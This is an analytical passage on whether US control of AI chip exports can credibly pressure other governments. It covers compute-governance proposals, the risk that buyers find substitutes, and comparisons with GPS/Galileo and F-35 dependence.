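Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the most developed proposal for using chip supply to change other governments' policies. The proposal is modelled on the international rules for nuclear power. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for the largest training runs and monitor whether countries met them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries that produce advanced chips would refuse to export large quantities to any country the agency had not found compliant.

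Countries that meet the agency's published standards would get access, and those that fail would be refused. A country that failed could reform and regain access, which Belfield contrasts with the existing controls on China. Published standards should help keep *q* low, because an agency applying them would be more predictable than a government deciding case by case.

Belfield thinks the threat would last because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. A company competing at the frontier must keep buying new generations, so even a large stock soon loses its value. He also argues the supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one. The nuclear goods that governments jointly control each have six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take part.

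Both points are good, but the first applies mainly to countries and companies that want to train leading models. A health service running an existing model can usefully stockpile chips, at least for a few years. Belfield also says his proposals assume that more computing power will keep producing better models. If developers found ways to train dangerous models with far fewer chips, the agreement would lose much of its purpose.

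He concedes that the scheme would encourage smuggling and rival supply chains, and that it could seem to divide countries unfairly into those allowed to have a technology and those that aren't. The Gulf states might resent it, and China might see it as hostile. He answers that the export controls already create these problems and will probably continue anyway. That is a fair answer about smuggling, but a country might tolerate controls aimed at China and still object to a foreign agency inspecting its own data centres.

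*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to stop dangerous training runs worldwide. It would combine export controls and production limits with restrictions built into the chips. The proposal does not assume that governments are ready to agree to it.

All these proposals are about AI safety, so they give little support to using chips to influence tariffs or oil production. The two aims could even conflict. If the United States withheld chips over a trade dispute from a country that met every safety standard, other countries would have less reason to meet the standards.

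### The dispute over substitution

One critic of the controls is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which favours policies that help American chip makers compete. It warns that losing foreign customers could eventually weaken the technology that gives Washington its leverage, because American companies pay for research out of their sales.

Other critics expect buyers to find substitutes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a CSIS analysis warning that Chinese companies' efforts to design American parts out of their products could make controls "less effective as a longer-term barrier". It also cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

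Chatham House argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread, better algorithms reduce the need for advanced chips, and spreading AI through an economy may matter more than having the best model. It proposes adding controls on cloud access and model use, coordinated with allies, so that getting round one restriction would not be enough.

These objections have reasonable replies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that a separate CSIS study of 30 companies found the controls had not harmed innovation. That study appeared in 2024, during a boom in chip sales, so it may not show what would happen in a weaker market. On substitution, China was already trying to replace American chips before the controls, so selling it more of them might slow that effort a little but is unlikely to end it.

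Belfield judged in 2024 that China was "years if not decades" from building its own chip supply chain. Huawei has since begun selling computing power based on its chips to foreign customers, so a supply chain good enough for ordinary inference looks much more likely to take years than decades. Matching Nvidia's best chips in large numbers is harder.

Efficiency is a weaker objection to denial than it appears, because a laboratory with more chips can use the same efficient methods. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. But efficiency is a strong objection to leverage over countries that only want good public services. If a new method lets a ministry serve everyone with half as many chips, the ministry loses less from a cut-off, even if American companies benefit from the method too.

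#### What the June 2026 order did to the market

The order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 helped rival suppliers market their own models. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and promised borderless access. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen the day after that. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

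Large models take a long time to train, so at least the earliest of these releases must have already been nearly ready. The order changed how the companies advertised the models more than what they built. Still, CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, reports that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers, and expects the damage to be hard to undo. Woodward and Rogoyski make the general point that coercing customers encourages them to leave.

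Buyers can run a Chinese model on the Nvidia accelerators they already have, so the quick reaction in June doesn't show that they could leave Nvidia just as fast.

### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation is the best-documented case of allies leaving an American technology they depended on. The United States opened the Global Positioning System (GPS) to civilians free of charge, but its military controlled the system and for years deliberately made the public signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability. Hein, a German engineer who worked on Europe's satellite navigation system, writes in the memoir *Inside Galileo* that this limited civilian users to an accuracy of roughly 100 metres.

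The European Commission's *Galileo* (February 1999) proposed that Europe build its own navigation satellites. The Commission had been willing to share a system with the United States on conditions that included "firm guarantees against disruption" and a full role in controlling it. The United States was unwilling to share control, mainly for military reasons. The Commission put the cost of a European system at €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion.

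President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000, and the US government said it had no intention of using it again, according to the official US page *Selective Availability*. In 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote to European defence ministers demanding that they abandon Galileo, according to Guney. Despite the US reassurance and the demand, European transport ministers approved the project in March 2002.

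In September 2007, the United States went further by deciding to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the feature. That was a much stronger assurance, because a later president could not turn the feature back on in satellites built without it. But it came five years after Europe had made its decision. The American military was also developing ways to deny GPS in particular regions, so a country could still imagine losing the signal in a crisis. SpaceNews reports that fear of an American shut-off had driven the project since the mid-1990s, and that American officials had "gone hoarse" trying to calm that fear.

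The European Commission wanted Galileo partly because it feared losing GPS, and partly to give European companies a share of a market it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. Hein thinks officials exaggerated many of the economic benefits, but he considers ending the American monopoly and keeping Europe among the leaders in high technology sound reasons for the project. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* calls European independence the main reason.

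One detail in Hein's account suggests that assurances can work. Most European countries had formal agreements with the United States on using GPS, particularly through NATO, and many of their armed forces saw Galileo's encrypted service as an expensive duplicate. The armed forces, which had written guarantees, were less eager to leave GPS than civilians, who had only a public statement.

Europe did not start offering Galileo services until December 2016, more than 14 years after the ministers approved the system. So a supplier can keep its leverage for a long time after its customers decide to leave. Europeans still use GPS, because most receivers now use both systems, but Galileo reduced what Europe would lose if the American signal disappeared. An American colleague told Hein that Galileo was the best investment anyone had made in GPS, which suggests that competition improved the American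 signal too.

Replacing Nvidia would be much harder than replacing GPS. Europe could launch satellites with a proven basic design, and they would stay useful for years. A new chip industry would have to catch up with competitors that were still improving quickly, and it would need machines that only one company makes. But a country can keep using the chips it has while it looks for alternatives, whereas a GPS receiver is useless without a signal.

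### Doubts about the F-35

In March 2025, after the United States abruptly stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence, newspapers across Europe asked whether it could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to allies. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025).

The denial did not address whether countries could keep their F-35s flying without outside supplies. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's defence chief, also said he had no indication that a remote switch existed, but he added that the programme relies on spare parts moving between the countries that fly the jet. As the title of The War Zone's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* suggests, a country could have full control of its aircraft and still struggle to keep them flying. Nvidia's promise that its chips have no kill switch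 is similarly limited, because it doesn't commit BIS to approving the next shipment.

Canada's F-35 purchase shows how slow and uncertain leaving a supplier can be. Canada agreed in January 2023 to buy 88 of the jets, and Prime Minister Mark Carney later ordered a review of the deal. By October 2026 Canada was firmly committed to only 16, and the review had no deadline, according to *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (Buckby, 2026). Sweden's Saab was offering its Gripen E instead, with engine overhauls in Ontario. The following month the Pentagon publicly criticised Canada over its military spending and the review, according to *Pentagon sharply rebukes Canada over defense spending and the F-35 fighter jet* (ABC News, 2026).

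Canada's procurement chief has called the F-35 unaffordable, so the review is not simply a reaction to American threats. If Canada bought the Gripen E instead, it would still need American parts and export approval, because the Gripen E has an American engine. A buyer who switches to a non-American AI chip may remain dependent on the United States in the same way.

### What would make a supply promise believable?

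Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments ask for the kind of assurances used in energy and defence:

- **Published criteria** would say in advance what could lead to a restriction. A buyer that stayed within them could expect a low *q*.
- **Consultation** would give a government time to fix a problem before losing access.
- **Exemptions for allies** would protect users who had nothing to do with the reason for the restriction.
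- **Remedies**, such as compensation, would make it expensive for Washington to break its word.

They also suggest that large packages of chips, cloud services and models include guaranteed continuity and a right to buy replacements. The United States already takes similar precautions for itself. They note that the president told American national security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

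The licence is the weakest point for chips. Published criteria would mean little while BIS could revoke a licence without notice or a stated reason. Congress could restore something like the protection that existing contracts had from 1985, or BIS could return to revoking licences only for violations, as it did before 2011. A law would be harder to reverse than a promise by officials, although Congress can also override an agreement, as it did with India's reactor fuel.

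The most reliable assurance is physical. If Washington licensed a large stock of spares and let the buyer store them at home, it could not take them back by revoking the licence. Like buying GPS satellites without Selective Availability, this would remove the ability to do harm instead of promising not to use it. It would also reduce American leverage, so some officials would oppose it.

Suppliers can't avoid this trade-off entirely, but they can choose which leverage to give up. Washington could promise never to revoke a licence over an unrelated dispute while keeping the right to revoke one if the buyer diverts chips. That would lower *q* for a country that kept to the security terms and leave *p* high for one that broke them.

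### Narrow terms, broad demands and time

Threatening to cut off chips would probably win security terms much more easily than changes in broad policy. In the earlier example, the country that owned most of its chips would concede up to $80 million even when it distrusted Washington, which could pay for a lot of data-centre inspections. To win a change in oil or trade policy that cost the country $2 billion, with *p* at 50% and *q* at 10%, a cut-off would have to threaten $5 billion of losses, or the first-year value of 250,000 missing chips.

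Another advantage of security terms is that companies can often meet them with little action from their government. In a separate model, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find that a dominant country can exploit the difference between a demand's cost to a private company and its value to the dominant country. Removing Huawei equipment may be a tolerable expense for a firm such as G42 and worth a great deal to Washington. A company can't deliver a military base or a new foreign policy, so Washington has to persuade the government itself to provide those.

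Some unrelated demands are easy to meet. A government may lose almost nothing by voting as Washington wants at the United Nations, and its vote is easy to verify, so by the test a private threat could sometimes be enough. But if the government expects another demand next month, giving in no longer makes its supply safe, and *q* rises. Repeated small demands could therefore reduce Washington's credibility faster than one large demand.

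How long the leverage lasts depends on the buyer. It shrinks as a country's chips arrive and returns when they become obsolete, but by then the country may have other suppliers. Clayton and colleagues' result about the last few per cent suggests that there could be little visible change until an alternative supplier has enough chips for small and medium-sized buyers, and then a sudden decline. That might take more than a decade if it follows Galileo's timetable, but Huawei is already looking for customers.
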